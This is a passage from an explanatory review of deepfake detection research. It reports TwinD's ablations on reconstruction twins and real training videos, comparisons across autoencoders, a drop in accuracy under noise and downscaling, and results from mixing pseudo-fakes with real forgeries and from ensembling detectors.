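The first row of the table also had no images from Casual Conversations. For a fairer comparison, Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector on only the real frames from FaceForensics++ and twins made from them. It averaged 91.3%, so replacing the forgeries with twins added 5.6 points when the real images and the encoder stayed the same. Adding real frames from Casual Conversations and their twins raised the average by another 3.0 points, and restoring the FaceForensics++ forgeries raised it by a further 1.8. Averaging the weights of the three runs brought the final score to 96.3%.

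These gains were measured on a detector that already has a strong encoder. TwinD's developers didn't train a small model from scratch on the same data, so nobody knows how close one would come to the 94.3% reached with twins alone. Making the twins also takes more than simple image edits, because it uses CogVideoX's autoencoder, which is itself a large trained network.

Comparisons with older detectors don't fill that gap. The original self-blending detector averaged 74.4% on the benchmark, 12 points below the Perception Encoder trained on blob twins alone, but the two differed in encoder, real images and recipe. DDA, which fine-tunes DINOv2 on reconstructions of general photographs, averaged 72.3% on entire face synthesis, against 91.4% for reconstruction twins alone. The twins' use of face images may explain much of this difference, but the encoders also differ.

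### Unfamiliar real videos

A lower score on a new dataset could come from its fakes or from its real videos. Yermakov and colleagues tested these separately by replacing only the fakes or only the real videos with those from the FaceForensics++ test set. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for DeepSpeak v1.1, whose real videos are webcam recordings. The detector was trained on twins and FaceForensics++ forgeries, but not on Casual Conversations.

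| | FaceForensics++ fakes | DeepSpeak fakes |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ real videos | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| DeepSpeak real videos | 87.8 | 81.1 |

The total loss is $99.4-81.1=18.3$ points. The loss from exchanging the real videos is 11.6 points if the fakes come from FaceForensics++ and 18.8 if they come from DeepSpeak. The average, 15.2 points, is the share of the total loss due to the real videos, and the remaining 3.1 points are due to the fakes.

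Adding Casual Conversations and its twins raised the score on DeepSpeak v1.1 from 81.1% to 93.7%, and 10.8 of the 12.6 points came from its real videos. BlenD's varied real images also produced their largest gain on this dataset.

Over all 19 datasets, the detector without Casual Conversations lost an average of 4.4 points because of unfamiliar real videos and 0.7 because of unfamiliar fakes. The effect of unfamiliar fakes varied by dataset, from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.5, and these partly cancel out in the average. This detector had also trained on both kinds of twin. One trained only on FaceForensics++ forgeries would probably lose more to unfamiliar fakes.

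Adding more real images doesn't always help. In a test without FaceForensics++ forgeries, Yermakov and colleagues added real frames from Casual Conversations without matching fakes, and the average fell from 91.3% to 89.6%. The network could then treat the new cameras and lighting as signs of a real video. Presentation attack detectors had a similar problem when Cai and colleagues added datasets that contained only real faces.

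### Other autoencoders and generators

No open-source generator in the benchmark uses CogVideoX's autoencoder, so the traces TwinD learns from it must carry over to other decoders. To test how much the choice of autoencoder matters, Yermakov and colleagues made the reconstruction twins with four other autoencoders and retrained TwinD. The next table gives AUROC in per cent, and the mean covers 17 test sets, each from one generator or one mode of a generator. Wan 2.6 is a commercial video generator, and FLOAT animates a portrait without a latent diffusion model's autoencoder.

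| Autoencoder for the twins | Mean | Wan 2.6 | FLOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 95.6 | 91.4 | 95.0 |
| LTX-2 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 67.5 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.0 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 79.6 |
| LTX-Video | 91.9 | 94.6 | 82.6 |
| KVAE 2D | 89.4 | 88.8 | 87.7 |

All five did far better than GenD, which averaged 74.8%. But a developer who chose LTX-2 would have had an excellent detector for Wan 2.6 and a poor one for FLOAT, and could not have known this in advance. Using twins from several autoencoders might reduce such differences, but the team left that for future work.

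TwinD uses CogVideoX, the best of the five models on the test data, and a LoRA rank of 32, the best of those tried there. This makes its result look slightly better than an operator could expect, but the effect is too small to explain the lead over earlier detectors, since even a rank of 2 averaged 95.2%.

Dataset averages also hide two clear failures by TwinD, which scored 96.1% on HydraFake overall but only 63.9% on the dataset's Adobe Firefly images and 67.9% on its GPT-4o images. B-Free, a detector for generated images, scored about 31 points higher on the Firefly images.

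Decoder traces may be just as useful in speech. *DeepFense* (2026) compares detectors with different pretrained encoders, classifiers and training datasets. The training dataset had a large effect on the results, and the classifier had little. CodecFake, which contains speech rebuilt by neural codecs, transferred best. It gave an error of 12.8% on In-the-Wild, the lowest of any training dataset compared. The paper suggests that codecs leave broad distortions that other synthesisers share. However, no dataset was best on every test.

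### Noise and smaller images

TwinD's nuisance augmentation includes JPEG compression and blur, but not noise or downscaling. Yermakov and colleagues tested the finished detector with noise and with downscaling. The weaker noise in the table has a standard deviation of about 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the stronger noise about 25 levels. The scores are mean AUROC in per cent.

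| Change to the test images | Blending | Entire face synthesis | All 19 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Weaker noise | 94.2 | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| Stronger noise | 82.9 | 59.3 | 73.2 |
| Face reduced to 112 pixels wide | 91.9 | 79.1 | 86.0 |
| Face reduced to 64 pixels wide | 84.5 | 68.2 | 78.9 |

Even the weaker noise removed most of the advantage from reconstruction twins. On DF26, a dataset of videos from recent generators, the score fell from 95.8% to 55.8%. Adding noise and shrinking the video probably both hide the fine detail that contains the decoder's traces. An attacker can do either with any editing program, so this weakness matters more than a loss on one unusual generator.

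Under nearly every change, TwinD still had the highest average of the six detectors tested, although GenD matched it at the strongest noise level. Adding noise and downscaling to the training data would be an obvious remedy, but the developers haven't tested it. It might make the detector less sensitive to faint traces in clean images.

### Mixing pseudo-fakes with real deepfakes

Adding real forgeries to pseudo-fakes helped TwinD, but earlier work had found the opposite. In *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained EfficientNet-b4 on FaceForensics++ and tested it on three other datasets. It averaged 80.7% on those datasets when pseudo-fakes were the only attacks in its training data. Adding the forgeries lowered that average to 78.1%, although it raised the score on FaceForensics++ from 81.0% to 93.5%.

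Cheng and colleagues thought that the network was confusing different kinds of evidence, so they ordered the samples by how many signs of forgery each contains. A self-blended image has a blending seam, a blend of two people also has mismatched identities, and a deepfake has both plus a generator's traces. Their network answers one yes-or-no question for each sign, so a real face is coded 000, a self-blended image 100, a blend of two people 110 and a deepfake 111. They also mix the features of neighbouring classes, so that the network learns a gradual transition between them, and train it to turn the features of one class into those of the next. The average rose to 85.5%.

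Later detectors improved without this ordering. Adding self-blended images to the FaceForensics++ forgeries also helped the Perception Encoder, and TwinD labels everything except the real frames as fake. The stronger encoder or the lighter fine-tuning may be the reason, but nobody has repeated the 2024 comparison with only one of these changed.

### Combining finished detectors

Developers can also train detectors separately and average their output probabilities. Yermakov and colleagues did this with BlenD and FS-VFM, which was trained on FaceForensics++ forgeries. Over 15 datasets, BlenD alone averaged 91.3%, FS-VFM alone averaged 90.0%, and the two combined averaged 94.0%. Adding GenD with the Perception Encoder as a third detector left the average at 94.0%.

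The paper credits the gain to FS-VFM's lower sensitivity to blending, which lets it catch fakes that BlenD misses. This can explain only part of the gain, because pairing BlenD with any of the three versions of GenD, which do react strongly to blending, gave between 93.1% and 93.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a detector trained on real forgeries, regardless of which one. The two detectors in each pair differ in training data, recipe and often encoder, so the ensemble results don't isolate which difference helped.
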